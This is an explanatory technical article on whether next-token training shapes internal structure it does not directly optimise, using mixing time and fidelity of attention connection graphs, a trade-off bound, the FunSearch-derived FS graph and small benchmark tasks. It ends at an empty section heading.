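# Can next-token training discover internal structure it does not directly optimise? Mixing time, fidelity and related cases

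## What next-token training optimises and what it leaves open

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train it on an enormous amount of existing text, and for most of that training they score it only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The score does not measure how the program works inside. Trained models nevertheless have a lot of internal organisation, and it is often unclear whether good prediction depends on that organisation or whether the organisation is a by-product of training.

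*Beyond Parallelism* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2025) makes the problem narrow enough to study by focusing on two internal measures, mixing time (how fast information travels between positions in the text) and fidelity (how sharply it arrives). The paper concedes in its conclusion that training can improve these measures only as a consequence of lowering the prediction loss. Explaining when lowering the loss does improve them requires some basic facts about the loss, the training procedure and the network.

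### The loss

The next-token loss is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If three consecutive tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 using natural logarithms, and the average is 0.77. Raising the middle probability to 0.5 lowers the average to 0.54. The loss on a token is zero when p is 1 and becomes very large as p approaches zero.

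The model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score as −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The learning signal therefore comes from prediction error and weakens as the error shrinks. The slope has size 0.75 when p is 0.25, and 0.2 when p is 0.8.

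The loss can't fall to zero on real text, because the same words can continue in different ways. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, writes the loss as the entropy of the data (its built-in unpredictability) plus a term for how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. If "doctor" follows a certain phrase half the time and "lawyer" the other half, the best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5 and still has a loss of 0.69. As Thrampoulidis points out, a large enough model may have infinitely many settings that do equally well, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches.

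### The training procedure and the network

Those settings are the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, written together as θ. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss L with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters downhill, θ → θ − η∇L, where η is a small step size. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of text, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

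Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small network processes each position separately.

In attention, each position i produces a query vector qᵢ, and each position j produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The product of query and key gives a score for the pair, softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one, and position i receives the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters. The causal mask restricts j to positions no later than i, so the model can't read the token it has to predict. After the last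 layer, the vector at position i yields the scores for token i + 1.

To continue "The cat that chased the dogs" with "was" instead of "were", the network needs information from "cat" at the final position. Attention has to move it there, either directly or through intermediate positions. The loss depends on this internal route only through the final probabilities.

### When lowering the loss moves something else

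Let M be any smooth measure of the internals. After one small step of gradient descent,

M(θ − η∇L) ≈ M(θ) − η⟨∇M, ∇L⟩,

where the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". In the limit of ever smaller steps, which mathematicians call gradient flow, M changes at the rate **−⟨∇M, ∇L⟩**. *GRACE* (2026) uses the same formula to predict how a step on one loss affects another, and factors the product into the lengths of the two gradients times the cosine of the angle between them. For a finite step the formula is slightly off, by an amount that *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) bounds in proportion to η².

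So a measure M for which lower is better, like mixing time, improves while the angle between its gradient and the loss gradient is less than 90 degrees. If higher is better, as with fidelity, M improves while the angle is greater than 90 degrees. At exactly 90 degrees, M doesn't change, however fast the loss is falling. Mixing time is a whole number of steps, so the formula applies to a smooth substitute for it.

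Two parameters are enough to see all of this. Take a model with parameters u and v and the loss L = ½(uv − 1)², which is zero whenever uv = 1. The gradient is (uv − 1) times (v, u). Consider two structural measures, the total size S = u² + v² and the imbalance D = u² − v². The formula gives S a rate of 4uv(1 − uv), so S grows as long as uv lies between 0 and 1. For D the two terms cancel and the rate is exactly zero everywhere. Here are two runs under gradient flow that begin with the same loss:

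| | Start (u, v) | End (u, v) | Loss | Size S | Imbalance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (2, 0.25) | (2.04, 0.49) | 0.125 → 0 | 4.06 → 4.42 | 3.94 → 3.94 |
| Run B | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 0.125 → 0 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |

Both runs reach a perfect loss, where ∇L is zero, so every measure, including S and D, stops changing. Further training would never make u and v equal in run A, because the starting point alone fixed their imbalance. A similar result holds with more than two parameters. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) treats the matrix version, a two-layer linear network, in which gradient flow conserves the corresponding quantity and finite steps disturb it only at order η².

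Real training differs from this picture in three ways. Random batches add noise, and Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analysed how that noise keeps the parameters drifting among equally good solutions after the loss has bottomed out, so M can keep changing. In the solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), this drift favours solutions where the gradient fluctuates least, which are not necessarily the desired ones. Common optimisers also rescale the gradient before each step, and if this makes u move twice as fast as v in the example above, the imbalance is no longer constant. Finally, in language modelling the gradient never reaches zero, because softmax can't output an exact zero for a token that never follows a given context. In Thrampoulidis's linear model, the parameters therefore keep growing while the gradient shrinks.

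The rate can also be too small at the start of training, even for a structure that would help a lot. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) studied transformers without position embeddings, the signals that give attention the tokens' relative positions. Here M is positional bias, or how strongly a head favours certain positions. In a new network, all tokens have nearly identical vectors, so attention weights are nearly uniform. Gelberg and colleagues proved that both the bias and its gradient with respect to the query and key parameters are then small in every layer. On a sequence of identical tokens, the gradient is exactly zero. Heads with a strong positional bias can still develop, but they start slowly because a small ∇M limits the rate even when the loss is steep.

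### Four verdicts

The cases in the following sections call for one of four verdicts on a structural property.

- A *required* property is one that every model of the given kind with near-lowest loss must have. If the first word of a text settles the last, any transformer that predicts the last word well must carry information about the first to the position that makes the prediction.
- A *useful* property lowers the loss in a given architecture, but something else can replace it. Attention heads that concentrate on a word's grammatical neighbours seem to be like this, on evidence given below.
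- A *by-product* appears in training without itself lowering the loss, like the growth of S in run A. The point (1, 1) has less than half that size and the same loss.
- An *imposed* property is one that the designer secures, through the architecture, a constraint, an extra loss term or a separate search. The causal mask is imposed, and no amount of training removes it.

"Imposed" describes where a property came from, so a property can be both imposed and useful, as position embeddings are. "Required" is the hardest label to justify because it covers models that nobody has trained, so in general it needs a proof. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give one for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running state. They prove that optimising next-token prediction yields a model whose next k tokens no algorithm of bounded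 description length can distinguish from real text after the same opening. This is a strong result about long-range coherence, but it constrains the model's internal organisation much less than its output.

### Four tests

Without a proof, researchers can run experiments, the easiest of which is to measure the same property in an untrained network with random parameters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many rarely active features, which a second language model then tries to explain. In many settings the explanations scored similarly whether the transformer was trained or random, so a high score alone was not evidence that training had built anything. A finer measure did distinguish them, because features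 became less tied to single tokens in the deeper layers of trained models but not of random ones. Even a clear difference from the untrained network shows only that training changed the property, which could be a by-product rather than something useful. A property that was present before training may also be useful, even if training leaves it unchanged.

Measuring the loss after removing the structure from a trained model gets closer to the question, but it can overstate or understate how much the structure matters. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can overstate. The paper examines layer normalisation, an operation that rescales each position's vector to a standard size. Removing all of it at once from GPT-2, an older family of OpenAI models, broke the model irreparably. The researchers then replaced one normalisation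 block at a time with a fixed linear rescaling, training a little between replacements. The largest GPT-2 ended at a loss of 2.505 on held-out web text, against 2.480 for a control that kept its normalisation and got the same extra training. Most of the original damage seems to have come from the rest of the network having adapted to normalisation, but not all of it, because the remaining gap didn't close with longer training. On a second collection of text, the model made such overconfident predictions on a handful of sequences that the average loss rose to 130.

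Removal can also understate what a structure does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect and partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concludes that removal does not reliably measure a component's exact effect. It also notes that the repair is usually incomplete, so removal still distinguishes important components from unimportant ones fairly well.

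Replacing a structure with a substitute tests whether the model needs that structure or only the function it serves. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with position embeddings for 14 billion tokens, then removed them and trained for another 2 billion. The model could still work out positions from the transformer's causal mask, and it matched the held-out loss of one that kept the embeddings for all 16 billion tokens. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports a similar result in a model with 120 billion parameters, where the removal raised the loss by about 0.12 and the model recovered quickly. Position embeddings are therefore replaceable at the end of training. But a model that never had them finished with a clearly higher loss after the same amount of training, so a successful late substitution can't show that the structure was dispensable earlier. A failed substitution is even weaker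 evidence, because a better substitute may exist.

The remaining test is to add the property to the objective, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* for attention heads that concentrate on grammatical neighbours. Their models filled in hidden words using the text on both sides, so the evidence applies to next-token training only by analogy. To the usual loss they added λ times the attention between grammatically linked words. A negative λ promoted this structure and a positive λ suppressed it. After 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs, the ordinary model had a prediction loss of 1.77. Suppressing the structure raised the loss to 2.02 and cut accuracy on a grammar test from 0.74 to 0.67. Promoting it raised the loss to 2.39 and left grammar accuracy at 0.74. The structure helps, but promoting it beyond what ordinary training produces makes prediction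 worse, probably because it keeps the heads from doing other useful things. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly better loss than ordinary training, 1.75, but that advantage faded in longer runs.

In the two-parameter model, adding (u² − v²)² to the objective moves run A's imbalance from 3.94 to zero, and the final prediction loss is still zero, as expected when the loss does not depend on the property. Results from a large network are rarely that easy to interpret. The extra term also disturbs whatever else shares the same parameters, so a worse loss may result from that disturbance rather than from the change in the property itself. Training can also raise the measured quantity without producing the function that the measure was supposed to track. For example, an attention head can put heavy weight on a grammatical neighbour but pass along nothing that later layers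 use.

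## Mixing time and fidelity defined, and the trade-off between them

Information can travel from "cat" to the end of "The cat that chased the dogs" directly or through the words in between. The two routes differ in how many steps they take and how much of the original signal arrives. *What Makes a Good Feedforward Computational Graph?* (Vitvitskyi, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) defined mixing time, which measures speed, and fidelity, which measures sharpness. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde then applied both to multi-head attention. In their basic form, the two measures depend only on which positions may pass information to which, so anyone can calculate them before training starts.

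### A random walk to the last token

A feedforward graph has one node for each token position, numbered 1 to n in reading order. An edge j → i means that position i receives information from position j. Every edge satisfies j ≤ i, so information never runs backwards. "Feedforward" refers to this direction, not to a transformer's feedforward layers, the small networks that process each position separately. A self-loop, an edge from a position to itself, lets the position keep some of its own information. The causal mask alone gives the fullest graph, where every position feeds itself and all later ones. Sparser graphs describe models in which each position can attend to only some of the earlier ones.

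Now let a walker move along the edges, choosing at each step among the edges that leave its current position, all with equal probability. The walk matrix W records these probabilities:

W_ij = 1 / (number of edges leaving j) if there is an edge j → i, and 0 otherwise.

The entry (Wᵗ)_ij is then the probability that a walker who started at j is at i after t steps. If every position except the last has an edge to some later position, the walker always ends up at the last position, called the sink, and stays there. No other end state is possible, because the earliest position with any probability would keep losing some of it to later positions and get none back. If another position also lacked a forward edge, walkers could get stuck there and the definitions below wouldn't work.

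Mixing time is the number of steps until the walk is close to its end state. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. Here the end state puts all its probability on the last position, so the distance is the probability that the walker hasn't reached that position.

That leaves the choice of starting position. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde takes the worst one. Vitvitskyi and colleagues average over all of them, a version of mixing time studied by Espuny Díaz, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding up random walk mixing by starting from a uniform vertex*. The averaged mixing time is the smallest t for which

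(1/n) Σⱼ P(a walker from j has not arrived after t steps) ≤ ε,

where ε is a fixed threshold, often 1/4.

Averaging makes the measure less sensitive to a few badly connected nodes. For some random graphs, Espuny Díaz and colleagues proved that it cuts the mixing time from the order of (log n)² to the order of log n, because the slow starting nodes all lie in small bottlenecks. But averaging can also hide a real problem, as in their example of a dense cluster of nodes with a long path attached. If the cluster holds more than three quarters of the nodes, the averaged mixing time at ε = 1/4 is a single step, although a walk that starts on the path typically needs on the order of n² steps to reach the cluster. Similarly, a fifth of a text could be almost cut off from the last position and the averaged mixing time could still be very short.

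### Why the usual eigenvalue analysis fails

For graphs with two-way edges, mathematicians usually estimate mixing time from the eigenvalues of the walk matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain vectors. The largest eigenvalue is 1. The difference between 1 and the next largest eigenvalue, called the spectral gap, indicates how quickly the starting point stops affecting where the walk is likely to be.

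In a feedforward graph all edges run one way, so W is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the probability of staying at a token for one step. In a line, each token has a self-loop and an edge to the next token. Every diagonal entry is 1/2 except the last, which is 1, so the gap is 1/2 regardless of the line's length. In the graph with all forward edges, the diagonal entries are 1/n, 1/(n − 1) and so on up to 1/2, then 1, so the gap is also 1/2. Yet a long line mixes much more slowly than the full graph, as the figures below show.

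What goes wrong is that the eigenvalue describes only the eventual rate of decay. On a line of n tokens, the probability that a walker from the first token hasn't arrived after t steps is

2⁻ᵗ × [1 + t + t(t − 1)/2 + ...],

with n − 1 terms in the bracket. The factor 2⁻ᵗ is what the eigenvalue predicts. For a long line, though, the bracket grows almost as fast as 2⁻ᵗ shrinks, and the product stays near 1 until t gets close to 2n. By the time the eigenvalue gives a good description of the decay, the walker has almost certainly arrived.

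Another standard tool, a bound by Jerrum and Sinclair, fails for a different reason. Espuny Díaz and colleagues describe it as central to the theory of Markov chains (random processes like this walk, where the next step depends only on the current position). The bound uses the logarithm of the smallest probability in the end state. In a feedforward graph that probability is zero, so the logarithm is infinite and the bound gives no information. In the lay summary of *What Makes a Good Feedforward Computational Graph?*, the researchers write that they were surprised how little mathematicians had studied the one-way case, given its importance.

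### Repeated averaging and fidelity

A walker's arrival time says nothing about how much of a token's signal survives the trip. To measure that, Vitvitskyi and colleagues use repeated averaging. In each round, every position replaces its content with the plain average of the contents of all positions that feed it, including itself if it has a self-loop. The diffusion matrix Δ describes one round:

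Δ_ij = 1 / (number of edges entering i) if there is an edge j → i, and 0 otherwise.

W divides by the edges leaving the sender, and Δ divides by the edges entering the receiver. Attention works like Δ, because the softmax weights αᵢⱼ sum to one at the receiving position.

Put a signal of 1 at token j and 0 everywhere else, then average t times. The last position now holds (Δᵗ)_nj, which is token j's share of its content. Three quantities follow:

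- The *fidelity* of token j is the largest share it ever has in the last position, φⱼ = maxₜ (Δᵗ)_nj.
- The *minimax fidelity* is the fidelity of the worst-served token, minⱼ φⱼ.
- The *normalised minimax fidelity* is F = n · minⱼ φⱼ. An even split gives every token a share of 1/n, so F = 1 means that the worst-served token does no better than under an even split.

The definition takes a maximum over rounds because most shares rise and then fall. The first token receives input only from itself, so its content never changes, while every other position keeps absorbing content that ultimately comes from it. After enough rounds of averaging, every position holds nearly a copy of the first token. This is an extreme case of over-mixing, in which the representations of different tokens become nearly indistinguishable. The peak share is the most the last position could extract before that happens.

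### Four tokens by hand

Consider a walker on a line of four tokens with self-loops. At each of the first three tokens, the walker stays with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to the next token, so each move takes two steps on average. Getting from the first token to the last takes three moves, or 6 steps on average.

For fidelity, apply Δ repeatedly and read off the content of the last position:

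| Round | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.031 |

Token 1's share keeps rising towards 1, and the shares of tokens 3 and 4 reach 0.5. Token 2's share never exceeds 0.375, so the minimax fidelity is 0.375. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde gets the same figure for an attention head with exactly this pattern.

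Vitvitskyi and colleagues also give a closed formula for the line, the maximum over a of C(a, n − 1)/2ᵃ, where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. For n = 4 it gives 0.3125, which doesn't match the definition. The first token's signal accumulates at the end of the line, so the token with the lowest peak signal is the second one, n − 2 moves from the end. The formula instead uses the chance of exactly n − 1 moves in a rounds, which treats the first token's signal as fading like the others. Replacing n − 1 with n − 2 gives the correct value, 0.375. The discrepancy vanishes as the line gets longer.

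If the same four tokens have all forward edges, the walker at token 3 stays or finishes with equal probability, which takes 2 steps on average. From token 2 it stays, moves to token 3 or finishes, each with probability 1/3, so the expected number of steps h satisfies h = 1 + (h + 2 + 0)/3, which gives h = 2.5. From token 1, h = 1 + (h + 2.5 + 2 + 0)/4, which gives h ≈ 2.83. On average, the walker finishes more than twice as fast as on the line.

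The averaging does worse. After one round, the last position holds exactly 0.25 of every token. In the second round, token 1's share rises to 0.52 and token 2's to 0.27, but token 3's drops to 0.15 and never recovers. The minimax fidelity is 0.25.

| | Line | All forward edges |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps, first token to last | 6 | 2.83 |
| Averaged mixing time (ε = 1/4) | 5 | 3 |
| Mixing time from the worst start (ε = 1/4) | 7 | 4 |
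| Minimax fidelity | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Normalised minimax fidelity F | 1.5 | 1 |

Lower mixing time is better because information travels faster, and higher fidelity is better because information arrives sharper. The line does well on fidelity but poorly on mixing time.

### How the gap grows with length

The expected travel time on a line of n tokens is 2(n − 1) steps, so it grows linearly. With all forward edges, it is 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(n − 1)), or roughly ln n + 1.6. This growth is logarithmic because each jump lands at a random point in the remaining text, cutting the remaining distance by about half on average.

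Fidelity, by contrast, is higher on the line for large n. With all forward edges, the minimax fidelity is always 1/n, so the normalised fidelity F is 1 at every length. On the line, repeated averaging spreads a signal into a bell curve, whose width is proportional to √n by the time it has travelled n positions. Its peak is therefore about 1/√(πn), which shrinks towards zero much more slowly than 1/n, so F grows as √(n/π).

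For a text of 1,024 tokens, the line needs 2,046 expected steps and has F ≈ 18. The full graph needs about 8.5 steps and has F = 1.

Sliding-window attention lies between these extremes. Suppose each token receives information from itself and the w − 1 tokens before it, so w = 2 is the line. When the text is much longer than the window, the walker advances (w − 1)/2 positions per step on average and needs about 2n/(w − 1) steps. A wider window reduces the number of steps but also widens the bell curve, which lowers F, since F is about √(3n/(π(w + 1))). With 1,024 tokens and a window of 32, the walker needs roughly 70 steps and F is between 5 and 6.

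A graph can also do badly on both mixing time and fidelity. Vitvitskyi and colleagues tried graphs in which each position is connected to a fixed number of randomly chosen earlier positions, and these had slower mixing and lower fidelity than the full graph. They suspect this is because random choice is likely to leave some positions without any forward edge, which creates extra sinks, and because it doesn't favour recent tokens, whose signals fade fastest under repeated averaging.

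### The bound from the backward walk

Are the line and the full graph just two badly chosen designs, or is there a real limit on having both? Tjandra, Wigderson and colleagues, in *Feedforward Mixing is as Sharp as it is Slow in Reverse*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proved that there is a limit. For every feedforward graph with a single source (the first token) and a single sink (the last),

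**F ≤ (8/3) · T_bwd**,

where T_bwd is the backward mixing time. To get it, reverse every edge and measure how long a random walk takes to reach the first token.

A backward walk can describe information that only travels forwards because the walk traces the same averaging process from the receiving end. At position i, the backward walker follows one of the edges that enter i, each with equal probability, and those probabilities are row i of Δ. If the walker starts at the last token, its probability of being at token j after t steps is (Δᵗ)_nj, which is also token j's share of the last position after t rounds. The fidelity φⱼ is therefore the highest probability, over all t, that the walker is at token j after t steps.

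From here a short argument gives the bound, including the constant, if T_bwd is the mixing time from the worst start with ε = 1/4:

1. Let A be the expected number of steps the backward walker needs to get from the last token to the first. It spends those A steps on the other n − 1 tokens, so at least one of them gets no more than A/(n − 1) of the walker's time.
2. The probability of finding the walker at that token at any one moment can't exceed the expected total time it spends there. The minimax fidelity is therefore at most A/(n − 1), and F is at most A · n/(n − 1).
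3. After T_bwd steps at most a quarter of walks are unfinished, after twice as many at most a sixteenth, and so on. Hence A ≤ T_bwd · (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...) = (4/3) · T_bwd.
4. Since n/(n − 1) is never more than 2, F ≤ (8/3) · T_bwd.

So a walker that returns quickly to the first token can't spend much time at every token along the way. At least one token gets only a small share of the walker's time, and that token determines the minimax fidelity.

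The bound becomes a trade-off when the forward and backward mixing times are equal. Tjandra and colleagues call such graphs symmetric. The line, the sliding window and the full graph are all symmetric, because reversing the edges and renumbering the tokens from the other end gives back the same graph. For symmetric graphs, F ≤ (8/3) · T_fwd, where T_fwd is the forward mixing time, so if T_fwd grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, F can't grow any faster. At a million tokens, the full graph takes about 15 expected steps in either direction. By step 2, no graph with a backward walk that short can have an F above about 15, whereas the line's F at that length is 564.

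The bound is much less informative for slow graphs. On the line of 1,024 tokens, step 2 allows an F of up to about 2,000 but the actual value is 18, so a slow backward walk allows high fidelity without guaranteeing it.

The theorem is less restrictive for graphs that mix quickly forwards and slowly backwards. Tjandra and colleagues show that the backward mixing time can exceed the forward one by at most a factor of order n, which is large for a long text. But asymmetry alone doesn't guarantee sharpness. If we add a direct edge from every token in the line to the last one, a forward walker finishes in fewer than 3 expected steps, however long the text is. The backward walk still takes a number of steps proportional to n, because after leaving the last token it mostly has to move down the line one token at a time. Yet F is only 1, because the added edges make the last position average over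 all n tokens, and the token just before it never gets a share above 1/n.

### What the bound means for training

The argument above doesn't assume that all edges have equal weight, so it also holds when the backward walker follows learned attention weights, as long as the same weights apply in every round. For any such attention pattern, the speed of the backward walk limits the worst-served token's share. This limit holds whether the pattern comes from gradient descent on the next-token loss, training with an extra loss term that rewards fidelity, or an automated search over graphs like the one in the next section. The choice of method affects only which of the possible patterns the model ends up with.

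For long texts, no symmetric pattern has both the best mixing time and the best fidelity. The better question about indirect selection is therefore which compromise next-token training leads to, and whether that compromise is related to the text the model is trained to predict.

The best compromise between speed and sharpness probably depends on the task. To find the largest number in a list, the last position needs a sharp signal from one token, whereas to find whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, it needs information from every token. Vitvitskyi and colleagues used both tasks in their experiments because they are opposite extremes in this respect. Ordinary text presumably involves a mix of these demands, so it isn't obvious that one fixed balance is best for all of it.

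Gelberg and colleagues showed that an untrained transformer without position embeddings has nearly uniform attention weights. It therefore starts close to the full graph, with very fast mixing and F near 1. At 1,024 tokens, the bound allows an F of up to about 8.5 at the full graph's mixing speed, so it doesn't prevent training from raising fidelity at first without slowing mixing. Whether reducing the loss also raises fidelity depends on the angle between the two gradients. Minimax fidelity is awkward for gradient methods because it has kinks where the worst-served token changes, and the gradient formula holds only between those kinks.

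### What the measures leave out

Both measures describe a transformer with most of its parts removed, and some of the missing parts could make up for a poor score.

The biggest simplification is uniform averaging, which gives every allowed edge the same weight, whereas a trained head computes different weights for each text. If the last position in the full graph puts 0.9 of its attention on "cat", then "cat" has a fidelity of at least 0.9 for that sentence, although the graph's minimax fidelity is only 1/n. One can compute the measures from the learned weights instead, and the bound still holds. But minimax fidelity depends on the token with the lowest fidelity, which may well be irrelevant to the prediction, so a low value for one sentence is weak evidence that the model lost information it needed.

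The measures also leave out learned values. Real attention moves value vectors, not the tokens' content itself. Different heads can write different information into different directions of the receiving vector, and a later layer can pick out one direction and amplify it. A share of 0.01 might therefore be usable if nothing else occupies that direction, or it might get lost among rounding errors and other signals, and fidelity would be the same either way.

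Feedforward layers are also missing. They can transform a signal between rounds of averaging, for instance by strengthening a faint feature or erasing an irrelevant one, whereas plain averaging can only dilute it. A token's influence on the final prediction of a real transformer may therefore be much larger or much smaller than its share suggests.

Finally, fidelity takes the best round out of an unlimited number, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. On the line of 1,024 tokens, the second token's share of the last position peaks after more than 2,000 rounds. Vitvitskyi and colleagues assume that a network deeper than the best round could preserve the peak in its residual stream. A shallower network would not reach the peak. With 48 layers of one-step attention, nothing from the second token would reach the end of that line, so the line's F of 18 would not help the model.

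## A connection pattern found by optimising the two measures directly

The full graph mixes information quickly but blurs every token, while the line keeps tokens sharper but needs thousands of steps on a long text. Vitvitskyi and colleagues wanted a graph between these two that also gave each position few incoming edges, because earlier work had linked large numbers of incoming edges to information loss on long inputs. They couldn't design one by hand, so they ran an automated search that scored candidates on mixing time and fidelity. The resulting graph is a useful comparison for next-token training, which doesn't directly optimise either measure.

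### Graphs designed by hand

Random graphs do worse than the full graph on both measures, and they can leave many tokens with no edge to any later position. If each token in a text of 1,024 receives information from itself and 10 random earlier tokens, about 92 tokens on average have no such edge. Most of them are near the end, because fewer later positions could have an edge from them, so the last position receives no information from many of the most recent tokens.

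Expanders are a standard kind of sparse graph that mixes quickly, in which every small group of nodes has many neighbours outside the group. The usual expanders have two-way edges, so Vitvitskyi and colleagues put the nodes in random order and kept only the forward direction of each edge. The resulting graph again did worse than the full graph on both measures.

They then tried a Poisson graph, which favours recent tokens. Working backwards through the text, each position skips each earlier token with probability p and connects to the rest until it reaches its edge limit. With p = 0 this is a sliding window. The best balance came at p = 0.2, but mixing time was still hard to control. Skipping a fifth of the tokens makes the average jump only 1.25 times as long, so at 1,024 tokens and 32 incoming edges the walker takes about 55 steps, compared with about 70 for the sliding window. The number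 of steps still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### What FunSearch found

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, an evolutionary search over computer programs. A pretrained language model writes variations on the best programs so far, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the high-scoring programs become the starting point for the next variations. The language model here only proposes programs, and isn't the network whose connections are being designed.

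Vitvitskyi and colleagues used FunSearch to maximise minimax fidelity while keeping mixing time below 2 log₂ n. For 1,024 tokens, that limit is 20 steps, two fewer than the upper bound of 2 + 2 log₂ n that they had proved for the full graph.

The most promising solution divides the text into about log n consecutive blocks and connects every token to every token in the next block. Blocks have almost no internal edges, except the last one, which has every forward edge.

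An idealised version with ten blocks of about 102 tokens shows why this works. A walker from the first block moves to the next block at almost every step, so it reaches the last block after about 9 steps. It needs about 5 more to find the last token, for a total of 14, against 8.5 for the full graph. A position in the middle of the text averages over about 103 tokens instead of everything before it. Since there are hardly any edges within blocks, signals that leave a block together also arrive together, which sharpens their peak. The normalised fidelity F is about 4.7, compared with 1 for the full graph. A sliding window of 32 has a slightly higher F, between 5 and 6, but takes five times as many steps.

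This graph has two serious defects. The number of incoming edges still grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, and the graph works only for predictions made in the last block. A token in the middle of the third block receives nothing from the rest of its own block, not even from the word directly before it. A language model has to predict the next token at every position, so the graph would be close to useless for it. The second defect arose because the search objective covered only the last position. Optimising a structural measure directly can therefore fail to produce the intended function, just as optimising the loss can fail to improve the measure.

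Vitvitskyi and colleagues repaired both defects by hand:

1. They thinned out the edges between successive blocks. A perfect matching pairs each token in one block with exactly one token in the next, and combining k random matchings gives each token only k incoming edges from the previous block. The result is a two-sided expander, so information still spreads widely. They found that k = 4 log n gave a good balance, which is 40 edges for a text of 1,024 tokens.
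2. They filled each block with a smaller copy of the whole construction, then filled the blocks of that copy in the same way, and so on down to single tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the blocks shrink from about 102 tokens to about 10 and then to 1. Positions in the middle of the text now have much the same kind of connections as the last one.

The finished design is called the FS graph. FunSearch supplied its basic pattern, and people who knew what the two measures left out added the features that would make it usable in a sequence model.

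### How fast the FS graph mixes

Vitvitskyi and colleagues proved that the FS graph's mixing time is at most of order (log n)²/log log n, which grows far more slowly than the length of the text. The proof considers a very unlucky walker that enters every block at the first of the smaller blocks inside and has to cross all log n of them before going a level deeper. There are about log n/log log n levels, so the walker makes about (log n)²/log log n crossings. If each step succeeds with probability at least c, the expected time is at most that number divided by c.

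The theorem assumes that c stays fixed as the text grows, meaning that at least a constant fraction of every token's outgoing edges lead to the next block at its current level. Giving every level the same number of edges is a natural way to build the graph, but it violates this assumption because each level's share of the edges shrinks as the number of levels grows. The proposed remedy is to give each deeper level fewer edges, for example 16, then 8, then 4, so that at least half of the remaining useful edges always lead to the next block.

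For 1,024 tokens and c = 1/2, the proof only guarantees that the repaired graph mixes within about 60 steps, three times the limit imposed on the original search with FunSearch. The real figure is probably much lower, because the proof assumes the worst case at every stage. There is no matching theorem for fidelity, which Vitvitskyi and colleagues only measured on generated graphs.

### Three small tasks

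To see whether the measures predict anything about trained networks, the researchers fixed the graph and trained a network on top of it. They used three tasks:

- In the *maximum* task, each item has a value and one of ten categories, and the network has to name the category of the largest item. Guessing gets about 10% right.
- The *second-maximum* task asks for the category of the second-largest item.
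- The *parity* task asks whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even, so guessing gets about 50%.

Training used inputs of up to 256 items, and testing used up to 1,024. The FS graph generally did best among the sparse graphs, both at the training lengths and beyond them. On the maximum task, a Poisson graph with p = 0.8 did about as well, but on the other two tasks the FS graph clearly beat every other sparse graph. On parity, it also roughly matched the full graph with far fewer edges. Vitvitskyi and colleagues report no such match for the two maximum tasks, which suggests that the full graph did better on those.

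That result counts against fidelity as a general predictor, because the maximum tasks should reward sharpness and the FS graph has the higher fidelity. But a trained attention layer on the full graph can put most of its weight directly on the largest item. The measures seem more useful for comparing graphs with similar numbers of edges, which was the researchers' minimum requirement.

The set-up of the maximum tasks also favours fast mixing. The network applies one attention block log n times, or ten times for 1,024 items, so with a sliding window of 32, only information from the last 311 items could reach the end. Parity is a better test of the repaired graph, because the eight-layer network had to give the parity of every prefix of the string, which made every position an endpoint.

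None of these experiments involved language modelling, so they don't show that a language model with the FS graph would have a lower next-token loss than one with another sparse graph, or that an ordinary model's attention moves towards this pattern during training. The tasks also have a fixed rule for which information matters, whereas in text the relevant word might be anywhere.

### Why gradient descent couldn't run this search

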